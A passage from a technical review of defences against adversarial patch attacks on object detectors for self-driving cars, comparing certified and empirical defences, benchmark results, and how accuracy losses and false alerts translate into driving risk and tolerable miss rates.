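| Clean images: correct | 81.3 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Clean images: correct and certified | 57.8 | 63.5 | 39.5 | 53.4 |
| Clean images: certificate survives any one patch | 38.7 | impossible | 15.6 | impossible |
| Attacked images: correct | 62.4 | 67.6 | 49.0 | 62.2 |
| Attacked images with a changed raw label: correct and certified | 35.1 | 0 | 24.8 | 0 |

MRCert issues live certificates, and its clean accuracy is at most 0.3 points below PatchCURE's. VOT, which votes over fragments of the image, can also issue them, but its clean accuracy is only 71.4%. MRCert certifies a smaller share of images and needs more computation. Certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A certificate shows only that a patch did not cause the label, which may still be wrong.

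Extending this idea to detectors would not solve the problem of hidden objects. A live certificate could guarantee the boxes in the output, but a hidden pedestrian has no box. The car would need a certificate that a stretch of road is empty, and no defence can provide one for an area that a patch could cover with a picture of tarmac.

The term "certified AP" refers to a different guarantee. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang et al., 2020) uses median smoothing, which runs a detector on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the median of each box coordinate. The proof covers small changes to the whole image, measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If an attack's size by this measure is half the noise's standard deviation, each coordinate's median on the attacked image must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of its values on noisy copies of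 the clean image.

A patch changes the image far too much for this method. Turning a 32 × 32 colour patch from black to white changes the image by about 55 in L2 norm. Keeping the median between the same percentiles would then require noise with a standard deviation of 110, on pixels whose values run from 0 to 1.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Testing an empirical defence gives an upper limit on its robustness, whereas certification gives a lower limit. If an attack lowers a detector's AP to 70%, a better attack might lower it further. A defence with 70% AP under attack is therefore not necessarily more robust than one with 50% certified recall.

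*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is among the strongest methods that remove patches, and it relies on two clues. A patch usually has little to do with its surroundings, so PAD measures how much each small window of the image reveals about its neighbours. A patch also often differs in image quality, so PAD recompresses the image and looks for areas that change unusually.

PAD adds the two maps, keeps roughly the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated specks to get a suspicious area. A general-purpose segmentation model then divides the image into segments with exact outlines. PAD blacks out every segment that lies mostly inside the suspicious area and passes the resulting image to an ordinary detector.

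Jing and colleagues tested PAD and ObjectSeeker against 11 patches on the INRIA Person benchmark, which has 288 test photographs of pedestrians. The right-hand column shows the average result over all 11 patches.

| Detector | Defence | Clean AP | Mean AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | none | 96.1 | 55.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | ObjectSeeker | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | PAD | 96.1 | 86.8 |
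| YOLOv3 | none | 96.4 | 62.3 |
| YOLOv3 | ObjectSeeker | 95.8 | 54.9 |
| YOLOv3 | PAD | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| YOLOv5s | none | 95.7 | 37.5 |
| YOLOv5s | ObjectSeeker | 91.6 | 39.8 |
| YOLOv5s | PAD | 96.2 | 74.3 |

ObjectSeeker gave no consistent benefit, but nearly all of these attacks fall outside its guarantee. Nine of them put a patch on almost every visible pedestrian. The other two use a single patch in the corner of the image, and Jing and colleagues point out that ObjectSeeker defends only against hiding. Against the larger corner patch, Faster R-CNN's AP was 4.6% with ObjectSeeker and 3.8% without it. Many confident false boxes can lower AP that far even if every person still has a box, and ObjectSeeker doesn't remove them. These results don't contradict the proof, but they show that it doesn't cover many published attacks.

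Nobody designed these 11 patches to defeat PAD. In the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, PAD also largely withstood attacks that did target it, but it took about 30 seconds per image, far longer than even ObjectSeeker's 121 runs. Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches with a phone from up to nine metres away. Several simpler defences did better than PAD on these photos. PAD tended to mistake people for patches and black them out, which for a car is as bad as the attack itself.

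The physical test may also have weakened one of PAD's two clues, the difference in image quality between a patch and its surroundings. Jing and colleagues note that this difference is most pronounced when someone pastes a patch into a digital picture. A printed patch is photographed by the same camera as everything around it.

### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector itself and adds nothing to its running time. For about half of the objects, *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) chooses a random square within the object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and keeps the 32 where changes would most increase the detector's error. It alters the pixels in those 32 squares by up to a quarter of their range and adds a much fainter disturbance, at most 4/255, to the entire image. The detector learns to find objects despite both.

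The faint disturbance was essential. The Faster R-CNN trained with patches alone scored 35.4% under a patch attack, slightly below the 37.3% of a model not trained against attacks. Adding the disturbance raised the score to 72.8%, and choosing the most damaging squares raised it to 77.6%.

Li and colleagues compared PBCAT with 12 other empirical defences and gave the attacker full knowledge of each. The AdvPatch attack uses a printable patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT use clothing patterns that cover most of the body. The clothing tests used computer-generated people in real scenes.

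| Faster R-CNN, person AP in percent | Clean, INRIA | AdvPatch | Clean, generated people | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (removes patches) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvOD (trained on faint disturbances only) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lost 0.8 points of clean AP on INRIA and gained 6.1 on the generated people. Ten of the 12 rivals scored 6% or less against either clothing pattern. PBCAT protects against such clothing, which ObjectSeeker's proof does not cover because it certifies against only one small patch.

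PBCAT's protection varies with the detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT raised AP under AdvPatch from 2.4% to 56.3%, but AP under AdvTexture reached only 16.8%. The small clean loss may not be typical, because detectors tested on INRIA have to find only people, and an undefended detector already scores 96%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PBCAT slightly lowers clean accuracy and leave open whether robustness to physical attacks must lower it.

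### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, with 94,000 attacked images. Averaged over detectors, nine empirical defences raised person AP from 30.7% to between 56.2% and 76.5%. The best, NutNet, uses a generative model to spot regions that do not look like natural images.

The benchmark tests the two certified defences separately, against one attack, T-SEA. With a single patch and a YOLOv3 detector, AP was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. The uncertified defences PAD and NutNet reached 86.6% and 87.4%. A second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's AP by only 0.3 points, compared with 6.3 for PAD and 3.4 for NutNet. DetectorGuard's score is hard to interpret because the defence outputs no boxes when it raises an alert.

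The empirical defences are clearly better on these figures, but T-SEA attacks only the detector and does not adapt to the defence. Comparing the benchmark with Li and colleagues' tests gives an idea of how much this matters. Both used Faster R-CNN to detect people, although the images and patches differed.

| Defence | Mean AP, attacks that ignore the defence (Zheng and colleagues) | AP, AdvPatch adapted to the defence (Li and colleagues) |
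|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |

NAPGuard, which trains a second detector to find patches, lost most of its advantage, and LGS, which smooths out abrupt changes, ended up worse than no defence. The performance of Jedi, which looks for areas with unusually dense detail, barely changed. Zheng and colleagues explain that a patch without such detail is also a weaker attack.

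Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass, whereas under Li and colleagues' attack it still performed well above the undefended detector. Such results depend on the attack designer's skill and effort. ObjectSeeker's certified recall does not, which is the main benefit it offers in return for lower clean accuracy. However, its guarantee covers only about 10% of KITTI objects when the patch is on the object. PBCAT kept 77.6% AP against AdvPatch on INRIA, but only 37.8% on COCO, where Li and colleagues put a patch on every object.

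### Do certified defences cost more clean accuracy?

There are few results on driving images for empirical defences. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) tests one, ADAV, on dashcam videos from the BDD100K dataset. ADAV compares the detector's output with its output half a second earlier. If too much has changed, it traces the change to the pixels responsible and masks them.

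ADAV raised AP under attack from 22% to 36% and lowered clean AP from 46% to 44%. It processed 56 clean frames per second, compared with 63 without a defence. Mu did not test an attack designed to evade ADAV. For full-size patches, the reported precision of 83% and recall of 95% imply that ADAV's first stage wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean frames. Many of those flags do no harm, because the second stage may find nothing to mask.

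The same test included LGS, which makes it possible to compare one defence on two kinds of image.

| Defence | Images | Detector | Change in clean AP, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker | KITTI (driving) | YOLOR / Swin | −0.3 / −0.1 |
| ObjectSeeker | INRIA (people) | Faster R-CNN / YOLOv3 / YOLOv5s | −0.2 / −0.6 / −4.1 |
| PAD | INRIA | Faster R-CNN / YOLOv3 / YOLOv5s | 0.0 / −0.3 / +0.5 |
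| PBCAT | INRIA | Faster R-CNN | −0.8 |
| LGS | INRIA | Faster R-CNN / YOLOv3 / YOLOv5s | −0.1 / −0.4 / +0.3 |
| LGS | BDD100K (driving) | YOLOv5s | −8 |
| ADAV | BDD100K | YOLOv5s | −2 |

With YOLOv5s, LGS gained 0.3 points on photographs of people and lost 8 on dashcam video. Street scenes are full of small, sharp details that LGS may smooth away. The near-zero losses of PAD and PBCAT on INRIA are therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy they would lose on the road.

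ObjectSeeker lost more clean accuracy than PAD with all three detectors on INRIA. For two of them the difference was under 0.3 points, which means little on 288 photographs. The 4.1-point loss with YOLOv5s is more serious, but it may come from poorly matched confidence thresholds, which Xiang and colleagues say need adjusting for each detector and dataset. On driving images, ObjectSeeker's measured loss is smaller than either empirical defence's, although BDD100K is harder than KITTI.

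The evidence thus gives no reason to think that a certified defence lowers clean accuracy much more than a good empirical defence does. They differ more clearly in running time, since a PBCAT detector runs once per image and ObjectSeeker's runs 121 times. The two methods can also be combined, because ObjectSeeker's proof holds for any base detector, including one trained with PBCAT. PBCAT training could add some resistance to patterned clothing and multiple patches, but the combined loss of clean accuracy and the effect on certified recall would need to be measured.

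## What does a small drop in average precision mean for a moving car?

On KITTI, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker lower the AP of real detectors by 0.1 to 0.8 points. An engineer cannot tell from that drop alone whether a car would drive any worse, because it could come from errors in detecting distant parked cars that no manoeuvre depends on, or a pedestrian on the crossing ahead.

### What AP leaves out

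A car runs its detector at one confidence threshold, whereas average precision (AP) averages precision over all of them. Suppose detector A has a precision of 90% at every level of recall, while detector B has a precision of 100% until recall reaches 80%, and 50% beyond that. Both have an AP of 90%. But if the car needs to find 95% of objects, 10% of A's boxes are false, compared with 50% of B's.

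AP also gives every object of a class the same weight. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a distant parked car, perhaps only a few pixels wide, counts as much as missing a car that brakes hard just in front. A false box directly ahead also lowers AP about as much as one 30 metres behind.

AP scores each frame separately, so the order of the frames in a video does not affect it. Suppose a short drive contains 100 labelled views of pedestrians, and detectors C and D each output 90 correct boxes and no false ones. Both have an AP of 90%. Detector C misses ten different people once each, all on a pavement 60 metres away. Detector D misses one person ten times in a row as they cross the road in front of the car. At ten frames a second, D's error lasts one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14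 metres.

### Alerts per hour

False alert rates are easier to convert into driving terms than AP, because each alert affects a whole frame. At ten frames a second, a camera takes 36,000 frames an hour. DetectorGuard's 2021 rate on KITTI, 1.7% with YOLOv4, would give 612 alerts an hour, or about one every six seconds. The 2022 rates of 0.2% with YOLOR and 0.1% with Swin would give 72 and 36 alerts an hour.

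These figures assume that the KITTI rates hold in ordinary driving, which may not be true. The 0.2% comes from about three images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 216 alerts an hour. Xiang and Mittal also split the KITTI images into training and test sets at random, so similar images from the same drive may be in both. That would make the rates look better than they would be on unfamiliar roads.

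An obvious remedy is to react only to three alerts in a row. If each frame were independent of the last, an alert rate of 1.7% would produce three in a row with a probability of 0.017³, or about five in a million. That would mean 0.18 alarms an hour, or one every five to six hours. A rate of 0.2% would mean 0.0003 alarms an hour, or one every 3,500 hours.

Independence is a poor assumption, however, and small departures from it greatly change the number of alarms. Let N be the number of flagged frames per hour and q the chance that an alert recurs in the next frame. A share 1 − q of the flagged frames start a new run of alerts, and a share q² of those runs reach a third frame, so there are N(1 − q)q² alarms per hour.

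| False alert rate | Alerts an hour, no filter | Alarms an hour, independent frames | Alarms an hour, q = 10% | Alarms an hour, q = 50% | Alarms an hour, q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 612 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 77 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 72 | 0.0003 | 0.6 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 0.00004 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3 |

Even a 10% chance of recurrence raises the first figure from 0.18 to 5.5 alarms an hour and multiplies the second by more than 2,000. At q = 90% there are fewer separate alarms than at q = 50%, but the average run of alerts lasts ten frames instead of two.

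### Why errors persist

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second between frames, so an object 30 metres ahead looks only about 5% larger in the next one. If DetectorGuard's objectness predictor misclassifies a bush as an object, it will probably do so again in the next frame. But a borderline cluster may vanish when the image shifts by a few pixels. Real alerts are likely to include both persistent and brief errors, so the true alarm rate should lie between the figure that assumes independent frames and the unfiltered one.

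In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) followed the errors of three detection systems through two large driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and found that some lasted many seconds. One system tracked a non-existent object 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. A second system failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In a different scene, the second system missed the car directly ahead for 38 labelled frames, or about 19 seconds.

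These systems used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and one also used cameras. None was a certified defence. Kaul and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how long a typical error lasts. Their matching rule also counts an object as missed if the predicted centre is more than two metres off. On Argoverse 2, which has labels ten times a second, the team also found many short-lived false objects. Even so, a three-frame filter would not have removed a false object that lasted 19 seconds.

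Kaul and colleagues also calculate what persistence costs. For a false object at distance R, they compute the braking that would avoid hitting it:

a = (v − u)² / (2 · (R − (v − u) · t))

Here v is the car's speed, u is the apparent speed of the false object, and t is the system's reaction time, 0.3 seconds. Multiplying the average braking by the duration of the error gives a "false speed reduction".

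A car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 2.7 m/s² for a stationary phantom 40 metres ahead. If the phantom lasts for one 0.1-second frame, the car loses about 1 km/h. If it lasts two seconds and the braking stays constant, the car loses about 19 km/h, which is above the level that Kaul and colleagues class as most severe.

A system that makes fewer errors can still cause more unnecessary braking. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced 36,239 false car tracks, compared with 40,172 for CenterPoint. But AB3DMOT's false tracks caused about 50% more unnecessary braking, because they lasted longer or called for harder braking. On Argoverse 2, by contrast, CenterPoint caused more than twice as much unnecessary braking as AB3DMOT.

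### What the filter does to the guarantee

Waiting for a third alert takes another 0.2 seconds, in which a car travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h and 5.6 metres at 100 km/h. This extra distance is modest, but the effect on the guarantee is more serious, because an attacker now has to prevent an alert in only one frame out of three.

The guarantee survives only for objects certified in all three frames. In the 2021 tests with YOLOv4, DetectorGuard certified 30.6% of KITTI objects against distant patches. If certification were independent from frame to frame, only 2.9% of objects would be certified in all three. Certification probably persists too, since an object large enough to certify in one frame will usually be large enough in the next, so the real figure should be much closer to 30.6%. Assuming independence therefore probably overstates both how many false alerts the filter removes and how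 much protection it loses.

Even certification in all three frames does not guarantee an alarm. In each frame, DetectorGuard guarantees either an alert or a box that overlaps the object. An attacker could trigger alerts in two frames, let the detector draw a box in the third, and repeat the pattern. The car would never receive three alerts in a row, and the object would have a guaranteed box in only one frame out of three. This regular pattern would be hard to produce with a printed patch, but a screen might manage it, and the proof covers patches that change from frame to frame.

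The defence therefore guarantees only that any three certified frames contain either three alerts or at least one box touching the object. To use this guarantee, the car would have to react to a single box, but many driving systems ignore objects until they have appeared several times. In the simulated car that Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, received only objects tracked for four consecutive frames. The alternating attack would hide a pedestrian from that planner indefinitely.

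For video, Xiang and Mittal suggest running the defence on only some frames, as Xiang and colleagues do for ObjectSeeker. Checking one frame in ten would cut 612 alerts an hour to about 61 and save computation. The guarantee would then apply only once a second, or every 14 metres at 50 km/h.

### Extra boxes and missed objects

ObjectSeeker raises no alerts, so it loses accuracy on clean images by drawing extra boxes, or by missing objects if the designer raises the confidence threshold to remove those boxes. As a rough estimate, if a car has five objects in view on average, its detector has 180,000 chances an hour to draw a correct box. A one-point loss of precision would then mean about 1,800 more false boxes an hour.

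Many of those extra boxes would make no difference to the car. If the extra box is a "pedestrian" on top of a cyclist, the car already has to avoid the cyclist. The masks are the same in every frame, so the extra box will probably reappear in later frames, and a filter that waits for repeated detections would not remove it. A false box on an empty lane is much rarer if the detector is good, but if it persists, the car will brake unnecessarily.

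Filtering affects ObjectSeeker's guarantee differently from DetectorGuard's. A pedestrian certified in three successive frames has a box in each, but the standard certificate allows those boxes to cover anything from a sliver of the pedestrian to the whole image. Trackers usually link boxes by position, so an attacker who made the boxes jump in size could stop the tracker from linking them. The ObjectSeeker variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5 would make this harder, but only for patches far from the pedestrian.

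ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's AP on KITTI by 0.3 points. If that whole loss were a loss of recall at the threshold the car uses, a detector processing ten frames a second with five objects in view would miss an object 540 more times an hour, counting each frame separately. A detector with 80% recall already misses 36,000 times an hour, so this is an increase of 1.5%.

The danger again depends on how the misses are distributed over time. Trackers can bridge a gap of one or two frames by carrying an object forward from its last known position. They can't do this for a new object until it has been detected, and waiting for repeated detections adds delay. If misses are independent from frame to frame and recall is 80%, getting three detections in a row takes 4.8 frames on average. Lowering recall to 79% raises this to 4.9 frames, a delay of about 13 milliseconds, or 18 centimetres at 50 km/h.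 If the misses instead persist on the same objects, the same one-point loss could mean that the detector never finds one object in 100 and the rest are unaffected.

### Weighting errors by their danger

Several research groups have tried to replace AP with measures that reflect the driving task. Philion and colleagues use a neural network as a planner. They trained it on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's boxes, and compare the two predictions:

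PKL = Σ D( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

The sum runs over the future time steps. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. PKL is zero if the detections are perfect and near zero if the mistakes do not affect the car's path.

In one experiment, the team deleted five vehicles from each scene, chosen by distance or speed. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines AP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, was almost the same whichever vehicles were missing, but PKL was worse when they were close or fast. The worst error by PKL in a leading detector was a false box that made the truck ahead seem to be reversing, so the planner expected to stop.

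Philion and colleagues then showed online crowdworkers pairs of flawed detections that PKL and NDS ranked differently. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking of which was more dangerous, though some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. The result shows that PKL matches intuition better than NDS does, but it does not show that PKL predicts crashes.

PKL scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, a later paper (2023) on the same approach, warns that they are comparable only when they come from the same planner. Two defences could rank differently under a cautious planner than under an aggressive one.

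In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) evaluate detectors without using a planner. They weight each object by its distance from the car, how close it would come if both kept their speed and direction, and how soon that would happen. They apply these weights to both recall and precision, which they combine into a "critical AP". The calculation needs three cut-off values, and they tried 1,500 combinations on nine detectors.

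When a box had to be within half a metre of the object's true centre, critical AP ranked the detectors differently from ordinary AP in 567 of the 1,500 combinations. With a limit of four metres, the ranking changed in 1,425. In the examples they print, which come from the combinations with the largest differences, the detector with the highest AP lost its lead:

| Matching limit | AP, REG1.6 | AP, SSNREG | Critical AP, REG1.6 | Critical AP, SSNREG |
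|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72.2 | 71.7 | 78.95 | 79.03 |
| 1 m | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| 4 m | 88.9 | 88.6 | 92.6 | 92.9 |

The AP gaps here are 0.2 to 0.5 points, about the same as the losses from certified defences on KITTI. Weighting objects by danger can reverse a difference of that size, so a defended detector could be slightly better than the undefended one on the objects that matter, or worse on them by more than the drop in AP.

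In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2020, posted online in 2025), Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues compute a single score from an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and from the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) weights a missed object by how necessary it is to see it and how severe a collision would be. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) focuses on people such as pedestrians and accounts for how uncertain their movements are. Kaul and colleagues describe work by Lyssenko and co-workers, who used time to collision to evaluate and train pedestrian detectors.

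Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that most errors matter little. Depending on the system and dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. They count a missed object as critical if, at any moment during the miss, the car would have needed to brake at 4 m/s² or more. This overstates the danger because their filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the car's path. They recommend the metrics for finding failures worth examining, not for certifying safety.

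### How well AP predicts driving

Weighted metrics seem more sensible than AP, but they may not predict driving performance any better. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) studied models that drive directly from camera images and found that two models with the same prediction error on recorded data could drive very differently.

Schreier and colleagues ran the corresponding test for object detectors. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, for 16 detectors in total. They used each to drive a simulated car along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, leaving the rest of the software unchanged. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the number of collisions and with the simulator's driving score, which combines distance completed with collisions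 and traffic violations. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Metric | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

AP did surprisingly well and outperformed the two planner-centric measures, although Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself. AP with nearby objects weighted more heavily was the best predictor of collisions, with a correlation of 0.955. That weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score, because it favoured overcautious cars that completed less of the route.

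These rankings are uncertain because the experiment tested only 16 detectors. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.903 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.97. The experiment also used a single planner, and the simulator gave the car the lane layout and traffic light states directly.

The result is good evidence that a car whose detector has much higher AP will usually crash less, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a 0.3-point difference. A correlation of 0.903 leaves nearly a fifth of the variation in collisions unexplained, even though the detectors included half-trained ones. The correlation may also fail for a certified defence, because its errors are unlike those of an ordinary detector. DetectorGuard, for example, sometimes withholds every box in a frame, which none of the 16 detectors did.

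### No driving test of a certified defence

Neither Xiang and Mittal nor Xiang and colleagues evaluated their defence with a planner, a simulator or a safety-weighted metric. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker appear to be the only certified patch defences for detectors, so probably nobody has evaluated one this way, although another team may have done so since.

Most of these metrics need an object's position on the road in metres, but both defences output two-dimensional boxes in the image. A test would have to add a step that estimates distance, which would introduce its own errors. Once distances were estimated, ObjectSeeker's boxes could go straight to the planner.

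For DetectorGuard, the testers would first have to decide what the car does during an alert, because that choice changes the effect of a false alert but not the AP. If the planner treats the missing boxes as an empty road, the car briefly drives as if there were no pedestrians. If it keeps the last known objects, a single false alert may have almost no effect. If it brakes, the same alert could cause a rear-end collision.

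## How many missed detections can automated driving tolerate?

A detector with 80% recall may miss an object 36,000 times an hour, but most of these misses do no harm because they are brief, involve objects that the car would never hit, or leave time for another sensor to find the object. The number of misses a car can tolerate therefore depends on what share fall outside these three cases. One way to set a limit is to work backwards from road deaths.

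### From road deaths to missed pedestrians

An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Estimates for 2026 are similar. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter, and *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives 1.12 for the first six months.

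At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the human-driver rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, or one in about three million hours. If an automated car misses 36,000 views an hour, it stays within that rate only if at most one missed view in about 110 billion leads to a death.

Matching human drivers may not be enough. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) assume that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer than human drivers. They put the human rate at 10⁻⁶ deaths an hour, about three times today's figure, and the acceptable rate for machines at 10⁻⁹, a number inspired by airbags and aviation. By contrast, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which deploying cars only slightly safer than humans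 prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Crash data cannot decide between these arguments, because the first is about what people will accept and the second is about how many people die.

The table shows the remaining steps from deaths to misses, using round numbers. Only the death rate comes from data. The other numbers are assumptions to show how the calculation works. A "lasting miss" is one that continues until it is too late to brake.

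| Step | Assumption | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human death rate | 1.10 per 100 million miles, at 30 mph | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour |
| Target | ten times safer than humans | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour |
| Share allotted to camera misses | one tenth | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour |
| Severity | one collision in 100 is fatal | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ collisions an hour |
| Rescue | another sensor or the planner prevents 999 collisions in 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ lasting misses an hour |
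| Exposure | ten encounters an hour in which the car must react or hit someone | one lasting miss in 30,000 encounters |

Matching human drivers would allow one lasting miss in 3,000 encounters, while the 10⁻⁹ target would allow one in a million. With no rescue, the tenfold target would allow one in 30 million. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) replaces this kind of rough calculation with a general model that links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle.

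*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) starts from injuries instead of deaths. It estimates that a human driver causes an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours, and considers a target of one dangerous failure of the whole sensing system in 10 million hours. The comparable figure in the table, for collisions after any rescue, is one in three million hours. But the human baseline depends heavily on place and method. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 8,800 hours at 30 mph. This benchmark covers city streets but not freeways, and adjusts for crashes not reported to the police.

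The limit of one in 30,000 applies to people whom the car misses for too long, whereas recall is measured on individual views. Suppose a miss has to last one second, or ten frames, to be dangerous. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector with 80% recall would miss a person throughout a given second with a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, which is far below the limit. If ObjectSeeker's loss of 0.3 points of AP on KITTI were entirely a loss of recall, it would raise that probability to about one in 8.4 million.

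If the lost 0.3 points instead came from missing the same people in every frame, AP would be the same, but the car would never detect three in every 1,000 people, about 90 times the limit.

### Several sensors, and how independent they are

The largest factor in the table is the assumption that something else prevents 999 of every 1,000 collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how three subsystems based on different sensor technologies, such as camera, radar and lidar, could achieve this. Each subsystem classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the car acts on the majority result.

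A danger then goes unnoticed only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with a probability of at most p in an hour, and any two miss together with a probability of at most cp². There are three possible pairs, so

P(miss) ≤ 3cp²

The same limit applies to false dangers, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp². The factor c is 1 if the subsystems fail independently, and larger if a failure in one makes a failure in another more likely.

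With c = 1, meeting the 10⁻⁹ target means each subsystem can miss a danger at most about once in 77,000 hours, and report a false one at most that often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ hours of data would be enough to validate each subsystem separately, whereas validating the complete system directly would take 10⁹.

This saving depends almost entirely on the subsystems failing independently. The table shows how reliable each subsystem must be, given the chance that another fails when it does.

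| Chance that a second subsystem fails too | Value of c | Hours between failures each subsystem must reach |
|---|---|---|
| no higher than usual (independent) | 1 | 77,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 6 million |
| 1% | 600,000 | 60 million |
| 10% | 60 million | 600 million |

An overlap of 1% sounds harmless, but it raises the requirement nearly 800-fold. The testing effort rises with it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because sensors fail for different reasons. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in it, whereas lidar may report objects that are not there. These are good reasons to expect different failures, but their argument includes no measurement of c. Some causes also affect every sensor, such as a parked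 van that hides a child from camera, radar and lidar.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that neural networks doing the same vision task could make correlated errors even when trained separately. Using views from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation but did not remove it.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors, because each sensor preserves different information. For example, radar can confirm that something is ahead but cannot read the colour of a traffic light.

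Engineers have also tried to derive limits for individual sensors. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, 2017) expresses the limit as a rate, λ = 1/t, where t is the average time between safety-relevant perception errors. Which errors count as safety-relevant depends on what the car uses the sensor for. The study also finds that test drives can demonstrate the reliability of sensors that vote by majority if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent.

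A direct proof of safety would need an impossible amount of testing, which Berk (2018) calls the "approval trap". It proposes dividing the system into functions, deriving a requirement for each sensor, and estimating error rates by comparing sensors that watch the same scene, which would avoid having to label every object by hand.

*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of estimate on driving data released by Waymo. The estimates could come close to the sensors' reliabilities, but they were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. Comparing sensors also cannot reveal an object that every sensor misses, because such an object causes no disagreement.

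Redundancy makes a small loss from a certified defence easier to accept. If ObjectSeeker raises the camera's misses by 1.5%, and radar catches the same share of the extra misses as of the existing ones, the number of people both sensors miss also rises by about 1.5%, however strict the target is. The rise would be larger if radar caught a smaller share of the extra misses.

DetectorGuard's second network does not provide this kind of redundancy, because it works from the same camera image as the first. Glare that hides a pedestrian from one network will probably hide them from the other.

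### A pedestrian braking system with stated limits

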